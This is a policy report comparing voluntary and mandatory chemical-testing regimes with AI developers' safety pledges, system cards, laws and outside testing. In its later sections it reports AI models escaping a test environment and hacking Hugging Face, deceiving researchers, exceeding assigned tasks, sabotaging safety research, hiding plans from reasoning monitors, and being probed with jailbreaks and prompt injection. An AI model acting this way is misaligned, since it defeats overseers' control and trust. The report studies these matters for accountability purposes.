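| No company sponsored it | 3 |
| The sponsor never submitted the first tier | 5 |
| EPA asked for more data and the sponsor declined | 7 |
| EPA never decided whether it needed more data | 2 |
| EPA had the data it needed | 6 |

EPA reached a decision on 13 chemicals. It needed nothing further for six. For the other seven, it asked for more advanced studies and received none. These seven included benzene and toluene, two of the most widely used industrial chemicals. The sponsors had been willing to submit the data they already had, but the program stalled when EPA asked for new studies.

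The refusals differed, because three of the seven chemicals were flame retardants that their makers were withdrawing or had promised to withdraw. Withdrawing a chemical may protect children better than another study would, but it leaves the public knowing less about products already in their homes.

The Inspector General concluded that the pilot had failed to meet its goals and that EPA had not shown it could protect children's health through a voluntary program. EPA had kept the option of ordering tests but never used it. The evaluators also blamed the lack of deadlines. The sponsors of benzene and toluene took more than four years to make their first-tier submissions, about three years longer than EPA had expected, and EPA took almost three years to decide on one of the flame retardants.

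EPA itself caused some of the failure, in ways that had little to do with the program being voluntary. According to EPA, the five sponsors that submitted nothing dropped out after the agency stopped paying for the expert panels and expected sponsors to cover the cost. EPA also said the three unsponsored chemicals were poor candidates, since one was a pesticide and companies no longer made the other two. EPA never assessed the risk to children even for the six chemicals on which it had enough data.

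If anything, the choice of chemicals makes the program's result look worse. EPA had picked substances that monitoring had already detected in human tissue, food, water or air, so a good deal of data existed, and it expected them to move through the tiers quickly. It left out phthalates, which were in many toys, because other agencies were studying them, and bisphenol A, which was in baby bottles, because it did not appear in the monitoring data EPA used. These omissions drew criticism, but they can't explain why chemicals with plenty of data stalled in the program.

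The pilot covered 23 chemicals and had many other problems, so it is weak evidence about voluntary programs in general. The seven refusals are more informative because they match the larger program, where Bishop and colleagues found that sponsors turned down about half of the extra animal tests EPA requested.

### What a legal duty delivered in Europe

Under REACH, the European Union's main law on industrial chemicals, a company must submit a registration file with safety data to gain access to the EU market (Food Packaging Forum, 2021). The file goes to the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA). A company without a file is supposed to stop selling its chemical in the EU, whereas a late sponsor in the HPV Challenge could keep selling.

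The law applies from one metric ton a year, or about 2,200 pounds, though it requires less data at low volumes. Companies had ten years to register the chemicals already on the market. Citeline's *REACH Phase-In Registration Is Over* reports that companies had submitted nearly 90,000 registrations by the 2018 deadline.

Several companies often register the same chemical, so there are far fewer chemicals than registrations. National Law Review's *ECHA Updates Annual Evaluation Statistics and Recommendations to Registrants on Improving Dossiers* (2025) reports that the 15,500 registrations ECHA had checked by 2024 covered 3,200 chemicals, or nearly five registrations each. At that ratio, 90,000 registrations would represent roughly 19,000 chemicals. This crude estimate is more than eight times the number of chemicals that companies sponsored in the HPV Challenge.

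REACH also keeps working as the market changes. In 2025 companies registered 362 chemicals for the first time, according to ECHA's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), and nobody had to draw up a new list or invite them. The American program relied on a list and invitations, which is how it lost track of its 700 newer chemicals.

Compulsion alone doesn't explain all of this, because American test rules were compulsory too, and three of them covered only 45 high-volume chemicals. It also mattered who had to act first. EPA had to build a case for each chemical before it could require anything from a company, while European companies had to submit a file from the start. REACH eased the problem of companies that make the same chemical each hoping another will pay, since it requires them to share data and ECHA settles disputes when they can't agree. European companies had more time as well, and by 2018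 they could draw on studies that sponsors had already released through the Challenge and the OECD.

Compliance with REACH is also incomplete. A document the Council of the EU published in 2026 describes a "significant compliance gap", especially for substances and products imported from outside the EU. Companies that never register may escape notice, so nobody can calculate a completion rate for REACH to compare with the Challenge's 51%.

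### What ECHA found when it checked the files

ECHA examines files in two ways. The first is a completeness check of every file, which establishes whether the required information is there and the company has paid. In 2025, ECHA received 13,978 new or updated files and checked 31% of them by hand as well as by computer. It accepted 13,600 and rejected 151, about 1% of its decisions.

In a compliance check, ECHA goes further and assesses whether the data satisfy the law. It checks only some of the files, and most of those have needed more data.

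| Compliance checks | Files checked | Share for which ECHA sought more data |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 1,130 | 61% of the checks it concluded |
| 2016 | 183 | 92% |
| Reported in February 2019 | 286 | 74% |
| 2020 | 271 | 89% |

The 2013 figures are ECHA's own, and the others come from Citeline's *ECHA Report* (2017), Food Packaging Forum (2019) and the consultancy CIRS. In 2020, ECHA's 240 draft decisions contained 1,365 requests for missing information, nearly six per decision, many of them about harm to unborn children, fertility or genes.

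These percentages overstate how bad the average file was, because ECHA gives priority to checking chemicals with suspected gaps and high potential exposure. When the share of failures rose in 2015, ECHA warned readers not to treat the increase as a measure of overall quality. The 61% from 2013 is probably the best guide, because that year's checks covered more than a third of the chemicals registered for the 2010 deadline. Even if every unchecked chemical had a perfect file, about a fifth of the files would have had gaps.

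These figures aren't comparable with EPA's reviews in the HPV Challenge, which found gaps in about 30% of final submissions, so they don't show that volunteers did better work. For high-volume chemicals, REACH requires longer and more demanding studies than the Challenge's screening set, so a European file could contain that whole set and still fail. EPA was also reviewing data that sponsors had usually revised after comments, while many European companies were hearing ECHA's objections for the first time.

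The European record shows that a legal duty to submit data is not enough to make the data good. Companies needed an accepted file to sell their chemicals, but they had much less reason to make it better than the completeness check required. The law originally obliged ECHA to examine only 5% of files for compliance. By the end of 2024, ECHA had examined 23% of all registrations and 34% of those for chemicals sold at 100 metric tons or more a year. A company that submitted poor data therefore had a fair chance of selling its product for years before anyone looked at the data closely.

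The law made more difference after a check had found a gap. ECHA can turn its request into a binding decision, whereas EPA could only ask, and sponsors in both of EPA's voluntary programs often refused. A binding decision still takes time to produce results, and those results may not reveal a danger. In 2025 ECHA finished three assessments that had been waiting for data from compliance checks, and concluded in all three that the chemicals needed no further controls for the time being.

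The quality of registration files seems to have improved, though slowly. According to EU Transition Pathways, an EU website for industry, ECHA's latest five-year review of the law (June 2026) describes better files but also many chemicals that still await full evaluation. SpecialChem's *ECHA report highlights shift toward substance evaluation under REACH and CLP* (2026) adds that the agency still counts poor data and late updates among the main obstacles to its work.

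## What AI developers have pledged to test, and how many pledges were kept

AI companies have made two main sets of public promises to test their models for danger, one to the White House in 2023 and one at a summit in Seoul in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found public evidence that two of the 16 White House signatories had tested for every danger the pledge named. Of the 20 companies that signed in Seoul, 12 had published the safety framework they promised by early 2025, according to *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Neither figure is a completion rate like EDF's 51% for chemicals, because the AI pledges have no fixed list of models and no standard set of results.

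### The promises made at the White House and in Seoul

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024.

Two of the eight commitments dealt with testing. In the first, companies promised red-teaming, in which people try to make a model do harmful things so that the developer can find its weaknesses. Their own staff and independent experts would do this "for all major public releases of new models within scope", with significant attention to five areas: biological, chemical and radiological weapons; cyberattacks; the use of tools and physical systems; a model's capacity to copy itself; and harms to society such as bias. In the sixth, companies promised to publish reports on their models that included the safety evaluations and the results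 of adversarial testing. The other six commitments included sharing information about risks, watermarking, and protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

The first round of pledges, in July, covered only models more powerful overall than the industry's best, such as GPT-4, so a company well behind the leaders could release a new model without having to test it under the pledge. The second round, in September, covered models more powerful than the signing company's own best.

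The UK and South Korean governments announced the second set of pledges on May 21, 2024. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy of the text, lists 16 companies, and four more joined later. Their main promises on testing were to:

- assess a model's risks before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training
- set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, and check whether a model had crossed them
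- not develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds

| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 16 | 16, later 20 |
| Document promised | A public report on each major new model | A safety framework, describing how the company will assess and manage severe risks |
| Deadline | None; companies were to start at once and continue until regulations covered the same issues | The next AI summit, in France in February 2025, for the framework only |
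| Who was to check | Nobody | Nobody, though companies would share more detail with governments "as appropriate" |

The Seoul commitments set a deadline only for a framework, which is closer to a chemical sponsor's test plan than to its final data. Companies also promised to be open about how they carried out their other commitments, unless doing so would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit. Each company would decide for itself when that exception applied.

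### What the White House signatories could show

Wang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the wording of the pledge. They then looked for evidence in what each company had made public by December 31, 2024. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, and the whole group settled any disagreements.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI had the highest, at 83%, and Apple the lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cutoff. The results on testing were worse than the overall average.

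| Indicator | Companies with public evidence (of 16) |
|---|---|
| Red-teaming by the company's own staff | 7 |
| Red-teaming by outside experts | 8 |
| Red-teaming that covered all the named risks | 2 (Anthropic and OpenAI) |
| Published safety evaluations | 5 (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) |

Companies averaged 35% across the three red-teaming indicators and 34% on rewarding outsiders who report flaws. They scored lowest on protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues report that average as both 17%, with no marks for Palantir, and 23%, with full marks.

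A company's overall score is therefore a poor guide to whether it tested its models. IBM scored 53% with no points for red-teaming. Eight companies got all four points for watermarking because they made no audio or image models to watermark. Leaving out those 32 automatic points lowers the average only to 50%, but they added 13 percentage points to each of the eight companies' scores.

A company that scored zero may still have run tests. Like EDF when it searched the toxicity databases, the scorers could see only what was public, and most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything. The sixth commitment did, so the 11 companies without published safety evaluations are the clearest sign of unkept promises. But some of the 11 may have released nothing that the pledge covered, since several signatories mainly build products on other companies' models.

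Anthropic came closest to fully keeping its testing pledges, scoring all ten points for red-teaming and public reporting. It also had a web page that listed each commitment beside what the company had done about it, and Wang and colleagues recommend that page as a model for other companies.

The scores also depended on judgment. The two scorers agreed at first on 76% of the combinations, while two people answering at random would have agreed on about half. The paper attributes much of the disagreement to vague wording, such as a promise to "protect children".

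The scores also do not show that the pledge caused any of the testing. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the September group 45%, although both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence. The authors suspect that the first group's business was already closer to the practices in the pledge.

### Who published a safety framework

The Seoul pledge to publish a framework is easier to count, because a company either published one or did not. METR listed 12 of 20 companies (60%) with frameworks and six with none: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. Of the other two, IBM had only summarized its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Counting both raises the rate to 70%. Excluding both, along with xAI's framework, which was then a draft, lowers it to 55%.

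Few companies seem to have caught up after the deadline. There were still 12 published frameworks in December 2025, when Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed them in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. The newest scorecard is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. Seven of the nine companies it grades had signed in Seoul. By June 2026, 16 months after the deadline, five of the seven had published frameworks, but Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) had not.

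Mistral replied that the index penalizes companies that release their model weights openly, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). It said businesses that use such models can add the safety controls they need. This may be a fair objection to its grade, but it doesn't explain the missing framework. Mistral may have one that the public cannot see, because it has signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires companies to give EU officials a framework.

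A company can have a framework that promises little. Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria. Anthropic's scored highest at 34%, Cohere's lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The scores don't measure compliance, because the researchers adapted the criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and no AI company had promised to meet them.

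According to the Seoul text, it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a company's thresholds. Stelling and colleagues gave every company less than 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. Companies often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without attaching a measurable condition. An outsider could not tell whether a model had crossed such a threshold, so even companies that published on time largely failed to keep this part of the pledge.

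The Midas Project, a watchdog group that rated the frameworks, also credited many companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with addressing the misuse of AI for biological weapons and cyberattacks and the risk of models acting on their own. Journal of Cyber Policy published the group's announcement as *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*.

The Future of Life Institute lists Anthropic's and Meta's frameworks as "substantially implemented", and implementation of OpenAI's, Google DeepMind's and xAI's as in progress. Anthropic's rating, at least, comes from the company's own survey response, so it is self-declared, like a chemical sponsor's final submission.

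The institute also had seven outside experts grade the risk assessments that companies had carried out. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+, Meta a D+ and xAI a D-. The other four companies, Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral, each got an F. The experts graded against their own standards rather than each company's promises, so DeepSeek's F does not mean it broke a promise, since it signed neither pledge. Axios points out that several of the experts are known for their concern about advanced AI.

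### Promises that changed after signing

An AI developer writes its own framework and can change it, whereas a chemical sponsor could not change the list of endpoints it had agreed to cover. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework since September 2023, five of them from February 2026 or later.

Some revisions have added tests or detail. Google DeepMind, for example, extended its framework to cover manipulation and models used inside the company. But the Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if a model came close to a danger threshold. In some cases a pause now depends on what competitors do. The February 2026 version of Anthropic's framework replaced binding commitments with recommendations for the whole industry, which the company said it would not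 necessarily follow alone.

The Seoul text allows some of this, since companies may change their approaches if they explain the changes publicly. But the promise not to deploy a model whose risks exceed the thresholds has no exception for competition. A company that deployed such a model because its rivals had done so would break that promise, unless it had first raised the threshold. The institute favors strong action on AI risk, but anyone can check this finding by comparing the published versions.

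### Models released before their safety reports

Developers usually report their safety tests in a system card (also called a model card), a document published with a new model. In 2025, journalists noticed that several of these cards were late or missing.

| Model | Released | Safety report | Company's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Deep Research | Early 2025 | Weeks after release | None reported |
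| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | Late March 2025 | None by April 9 | It had tested the model before release, and a report was "forthcoming" |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | None planned | It was "not a frontier model" |
| xAI's Grok 4 | July 2025 | None at release | No answer |

Google's case is the best documented. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, write that Gemini 2.5 Pro almost certainly fell within the White House commitments, since Google called the model its most capable yet. If Google had tested the model, as it said, it had kept its promise to test but not yet its promise to report. The pledge set no deadline for the report, so Google could say that it was late but had not broken its promise. Meanwhile, people were using the model without being able to see its test results. The report appears to have been published eventually, because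 a later Fortune article (2025) described Google and OpenAI as having released models before publishing their system cards.

An OpenAI spokesperson told the news site TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was outside the scope of the company's promises. Yet the model outperformed some current models at programming. OpenAI's decision may have been reasonable, but nobody outside the company had the job of reviewing it.

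xAI never signed the White House commitments. In Seoul, however, it had agreed to report its models' capabilities and limitations publicly. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, notes that the company's founder had long warned of the dangers of AI. xAI did not respond when asked whether a system card existed.

Four cases cannot show how common the problem was, because journalists have little reason to write about a system card that appears on time. Some companies, including Meta with Llama 4, published a report on schedule that critics found thin.

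### Why nobody can calculate a completion rate

EDF could follow each chemical through three stages. The same stages exist for AI pledges, but only the first two can be counted.

| Stage | In the chemical program | In the AI pledges | AI result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signing | A company sponsors a chemical from EPA's list | A company agrees to general commitments | 16 companies at the White House, 20 for Seoul |
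| First document | Summaries of existing studies, and a test plan | A safety framework | 12 of 20 |
| Complete document | Results for every endpoint in the screening set | A report on each model in scope, covering the promised tests | No count |

The first obstacle is that no government has listed the AI models that need testing or the companies that should sign. EPA listed the chemicals it wanted data on, so everyone could see which ones had no sponsor. DeepSeek and Alibaba signed neither pledge, but no official count shows them as missing. The number of models in scope also grows with each release and depends on what counts as "more powerful".

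AI developers also have no equivalent of the SIDS. The White House text names areas of risk but doesn't specify which tests to run or which results to publish. The closest thing to a standard form is a questionnaire that the G7 countries launched in February 2025. The OECD publishes it with companies' answers. Of the six graded companies based in G7 countries, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had submitted answers by June 2026, while Meta, xAI and Mistral had not. But the questionnaire covers a company's practices and does not collect a fixed set of test results for each model.

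Finally, apart from the date for the Seoul frameworks, there is no deadline after which a missing document is overdue.

Each scorer therefore has to decide what counts as keeping a pledge. Wang and colleagues gave Anthropic 80%, Stelling and colleagues gave it 34%, and the Future of Life Institute gave it a C+. All three results can be right, because the first measures public evidence of specific promises, the second the content of one document, and the third the company's safety practices as a whole. The companies also have a large influence on the results because, as *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out, they design the commitments, define the risks and choose the criteria for evaluating them.

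### Which promises are now legal duties

Three US states have turned parts of these pledges into law.

| Law | In force | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report critical safety incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
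| Illinois's SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar to the other two, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |

*New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) gives the dates for New York and Illinois, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026) describes the audit requirement. Illinois is the first state to require such audits. They would give outsiders a regular look at large developers' safety work, which neither voluntary pledge provided.

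The laws regulate developers' documents more fully than their testing. Large developers that operate in California must now have a framework, including those that did not sign in Seoul. SB 53 also requires a public report by the time a developer deploys a new frontier model, so a system card published weeks late could now be a violation. But each company still chooses its own tests and thresholds, and California holds a company to the promise to halt a dangerous model only if the company's framework includes it.

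Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, defend this approach. AI changes so quickly that detailed rules could soon be out of date, they argue, and companies hold much of the expertise. The law lets companies design their own safety practices but makes them disclose evidence that the government can check. The authors also say that California will need to strengthen its capacity to evaluate and assess models. (One of them has since joined Anthropic.)

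Companies that are legally required to follow their own frameworks can reduce their legal risk by promising less. The penalties are also small. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, and New York's law allows up to $1 million for a first violation. New York's law applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a first fine would be less than 0.2% of a year's revenue.

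OpenAI may become the first test of the California law. In May 2026 it published a framework under which it would assess each new model for four kinds of risk, including loss of human control, and assign each risk a tier from one to three. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) reports that the company published no tiers for GPT-5.6, for an earlier preview of that model, or for GPT-6 Astra. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law at least three times.

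OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It had published test results for the models under an older policy, its Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach. According to the Midas Project, the older policy has no assessment for loss of control. OpenAI may have assigned the tiers privately, which would leave the question of whether it also had to publish them. Stelling and colleagues had warned in 2025 that it was legally unclear what would count as violating a framework. Still, if the pledge had been voluntary, OpenAI would have faced only criticism for a missing assessment.

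SB 53's duty to report incidents turned out to be narrow. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and gained access to the internet. They also hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover the incident. The reason is probably that the law counts losing control of a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, which it had originally opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

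### Federal access before release

Formally, the federal government still relies on a voluntary arrangement. An executive order of June 2026 called for a framework under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) argues that subsequent events made the arrangement amount to licensing in practice. On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, one of which had gone on general release only days before. Anthropic restored them on July 1. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

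The Commerce Department took a product off the market within days, so a developer has good reason to cooperate when the government asks for early access. EPA's threat of test rules was much weaker, because the rules were slow and left unsponsored chemicals on sale.

The threat does less to enforce the public pledges, because the department cited national security, not a missing test or a late system card, and a company could satisfy the government without publishing anything. In early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, November 2026). Outsiders therefore cannot tell which tests the government runs or what result would lead it to object to a release.

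## How good AI developers' safety tests are, and where the comparison with chemicals fails

A developer can publish a system card on time without giving readers a way to tell whether its tests were any good. The HPV Challenge had ways to deal with this problem, though they were often slow. AI developers have few equivalents.

| | Chemical sponsors | AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed set of tests | The Screening Information Data Set (SIDS) | None; each developer chooses its own |
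| Set methods | OECD test guidelines | Some public tests have fixed questions and scoring, but developers choose the settings |
| Study summaries | Robust summaries, detailed enough for an expert to judge the study | System cards, which vary in how much they explain |
| Comment before testing | 120 days, open to anyone | No public comment; some outside testers report to the developer before release |
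| Check of the results | EPA reviewed some final submissions | Government institutes and private groups test some models, if the developer gives them access |

### How much method developers disclose

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), the largest audit of published AI test results so far, collected 101,955 results for 5,816 models. It grouped them into about 50,000 combinations of model, benchmark (a standard set of questions or tasks) and scoring method. For 96.5% of the combinations, the record lacked at least one setting that an outsider would need to rerun the test.

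For most tests, the audit looked for only two settings: the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, and the maximum length of an answer. Both can change a score. A limit that is too short, for example, may cut a model off before it reaches the right answer. For tests in which a model works through a long task by itself, the audit also looked for a plan of the evaluation and the limits on it, but never found either.

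Developers disclosed even less than outside groups did. Across the 180 pairs of a model and a benchmark for which both had reported results, outside groups gave 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and developers gave 0.0%. The zero suggests that the automated collection may have missed settings that developers mentioned in a footnote or deep in a long document, though an outsider trying to repeat a test would also have to find them there.

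Few results could be checked against a second source, because only 1.8% of the pairs had scores from more than one party. Where several organizations had scored the same model on the same measure, their scores differed by more than the audit's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. Some of those differences may be due to chance, because the threshold didn't account for it.

The audit's findings on safety benchmarks were more encouraging. Developers were the only source of 0.8% of those results, compared with 15.1% for tests of long, independent tasks. Those tests also matter for safety, because a model that can hack a network by itself is more dangerous than one that can only answer questions about hacking.

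Most of the 101,955 results measure general ability, so the 96.5% is not a rate for the safety tests in system cards. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* looks at the cards themselves. Simula, a Norwegian research institute, compared that card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It found that outsiders could not reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest results. Some of the results depended on Anthropic's internal test software or its own scoring methods, and others on huge computing budgets or versions of the model that the public cannot use. The other companies' cards had similar limits. (Michael Riegler, who led the analysis, also co-wrote *Evaluation Cards*, so the two studies are not fully independent.)

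Simula also objected to how Anthropic presented a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. Anthropic included the finding in its card, but Simula thought the reassuring headline above it made the finding seem less serious.

Simula saw similar declines in OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes the model as on par with its predecessor at avoiding forbidden content. In the table below that statement, the share of acceptable answers falls from 100% to 92.5% on extremism and from 94.3% to 86.8% on hate. OpenAI says most of the declines in the table are not statistically significant, and attributes the hate score to requests to translate offensive text, which its policies allow. That may well be right, but readers cannot check it because the test conversations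 come from private user data.

### What a reviewer could check in one system card

OpenAI released the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) with the model on September 3, 2026. The card is long and in places candid. It reports that Astra reached OpenAI's "Critical" level of hacking ability and was less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating plans in its written reasoning. But a reviewer would have to trust OpenAI's account of most of the tests.

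| Test | What a reviewer could check | What a reviewer could not check |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, a public set of medical conversations | The score, by running the same conversations on the released model | Whether OpenAI had set up its own run correctly |
| Production Benchmarks, based on difficult user conversations | How OpenAI chose the conversations, and how an earlier model scored | The conversations themselves, and how the grader judged the answers |
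| Jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick a model into giving dangerous help | The design of the test, and the margins of error | The same prompts on the model without its outer safeguards |
| A simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks | The headline result, which was about half as many serious flags as the previous model | The tasks, and whether the flags were right |

HealthBench shows why it helps to be able to check test results. On September 22, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores because it had misconfigured the test. It rightly recorded the correction in a public change log, but people had been using the model since its release 19 days earlier.

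OpenAI ran the Production Benchmarks and jailbreak tests on the model alone, without the filters used in the public product. Outsiders can usually test only the model and filters together. The public product is probably safer than the model alone, but a good result for the product doesn't show whether the model would behave well if someone got around the filters.

In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a web page or document in the hope that the model will obey them. OpenAI's attacks succeeded 0.21% of the time against Astra, compared with 3.77% against the previous model. But OpenAI used the same automated attacker, GPT-Red, to train Astra and to run these tests, so part of the gain may come from Astra having learned to resist GPT-Red's particular methods. In its jailbreak tests, OpenAI guarded against this problem by taking half of the prompts from an attacker it had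 kept out of training. For prompt injection, it also had the security company Gray Swan run separate attacks, which are a better check.

OpenAI's card also describes outside tests of Astra's behavior by the UK institute and by Apollo Research, a nonprofit. A reviewer can compare those with OpenAI's own findings, but will have more trouble comparing Astra with older models. OpenAI warns that readers generally shouldn't compare scores across its cards, because it keeps changing the tests, the graders and the policies. To learn whether its models had become safer over two years, a reviewer would have to rely on results for whichever older models OpenAI chose to retest.

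### How early outside testers get access

Independent testers can fill some of these gaps, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that their access depends on the developer's discretion. Testers often can only send a model questions and read its answers, and they rarely get access more than a few weeks before launch. Government institutes in the United States and Britain have had deeper access to some models, as have METR and Apollo Research in pilot projects. The EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access but, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), does not explain what that means.

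Developers promise little more in their own frameworks. Stelling and colleagues scored one framework 10% on having outsiders repeat the developer's tests, because the developer said only that it might bring in outside evaluators if it needed their expertise.

Outsiders also see little of what happens inside the companies. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) finds that most outside evaluations have not included access to a developer's live internal systems. Even the evaluators who investigated how OpenAI's models came to hack Hugging Face could not question the model involved, and they had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

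SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows what even a short period of access can achieve. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, tested OpenAI's next flagship model on this timetable:

- **October 26:** SecureBio got access to several versions, including one without biological safeguards.
- **October 30:** It sent OpenAI its preliminary findings.
- **November 6:** It received updated versions.
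- **November 13:** It delivered its final report.
- **November 17:** OpenAI released the model.

The testers asked for help evading the checks that DNA manufacturers use to screen orders for dangerous sequences. With the outer filters off, earlier models had refused every such request, but this one refused only 2.1%. SecureBio reported the problem, and OpenAI supplied a new version that refused them all. Versions with the full safeguards had refused throughout, so the fix mattered mainly for people who had bypassed the filters or had permission to work without them.

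SecureBio had 22 days before release, while reviewers of a chemical test plan had 120. But SecureBio got the product changed, while a chemical reviewer could at best get another test. SecureBio chose its own methods and published them, along with a review of its work against AEF-1, a voluntary standard for independent assessments. This is only one case. Bishop and colleagues counted how often chemical sponsors acted on outside advice, but nobody seems to have done the same for AI developers.

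### When one model's results stand in for another's

Chemical sponsors filled many gaps by read-across, inferring a chemical's results from tests on similar ones. The closest documented practice in AI is OpenAI's use of a standard model's safety results for its "Pro" version, which uses the same trained model but follows several lines of reasoning at once. In its GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI says it treats the standard results as "strong proxies" for the Pro version because the two share an underlying model. It tests the Pro version separately where it thinks the Pro setting could materially change the risk or the safeguards needed.

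OpenAI has not always explained this. In March 2026 it released GPT-5.4 Pro with a system card that covered only the standard version. In a post on the forum LessWrong, *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, Parv Mahajan and a co-author complained that one of the world's most capable models had no public safety tests. Readers pointed out that OpenAI had used the "strong proxies" argument in its card for GPT-5, and that the Pro version was probably not a separate model. The two corrected the post but kept their recommendations. OpenAI had run its biology tests on the Pro version of GPT-5 as well, because the standard version was close to a danger threshold, but Mahajan and the co-author could not tell whether it had done so for GPT-5.4.

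There is good reason to retest. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a dangerous problem on each try. If it makes eight independent tries and can recognize a correct answer, its chance of success is:

1 − 0.9⁸ ≈ 57%

In practice the tries are not fully independent, and the system may pick the wrong answer, so the gain will be smaller. But the standard model's results still tend to understate what the Pro version can do. Mahajan and his co-author accidentally ran a biology benchmark on GPT-5.2 Pro instead of the standard version. The mistake cost $6,000 and produced noticeably higher scores. The standard model may be a better guide to the Pro version's behavior, such as whether it refuses harmful requests.

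The post's comments quote a simpler objection that Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, had made to an earlier Pro release. He wrote that if OpenAI skipped a full assessment because it expected similar results, "they should just say that."

Anthropic uses earlier models differently. It tested Claude Opus 5, including on five benchmarks of hacking ability, and then judged the results by comparison with earlier models. Anthropic concluded that the model's chemical and biological risk was no higher than that of Mythos 5, and gave it the same protections against those risks as an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic still ran the tests, but it used the comparison instead of making a new judgment about how much danger was acceptable.

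A mistake about one model can still carry over to later models that are compared with it, as a mistake about one chemical can carry over to others in its category. Anthropic had judged that Mythos 5 fell short of its threshold for helping to create novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". If that judgment was wrong, a later model that only matched Mythos 5 could also exceed the threshold.

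None of these developers skipped testing a new model because they had tested an older one. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists tests on topics ranging from jailbreaks to deception for a new model, GPT-6.1 Terra, even though it is a supplement to another model's card. There is a parallel with read-across, but so far it is limited.

### A model that failed its tests

In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, because of the model's test results. The company confirmed that the model had fallen short on safety (Ray 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). According to the Wall Street Journal, in internal tests the model had failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and taken actions beyond its assigned tasks (cited in Gangwar 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1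 Astra*).

OpenAI gave up a nearly ready product, though no law seems to have required it to, which is strong evidence that developers' tests are more than publicity. Under the HPV Challenge, by contrast, a sponsor could keep selling its chemical whatever the tests found. OpenAI had also set up alignment tests that a model must pass before the company's staff can use it widely.

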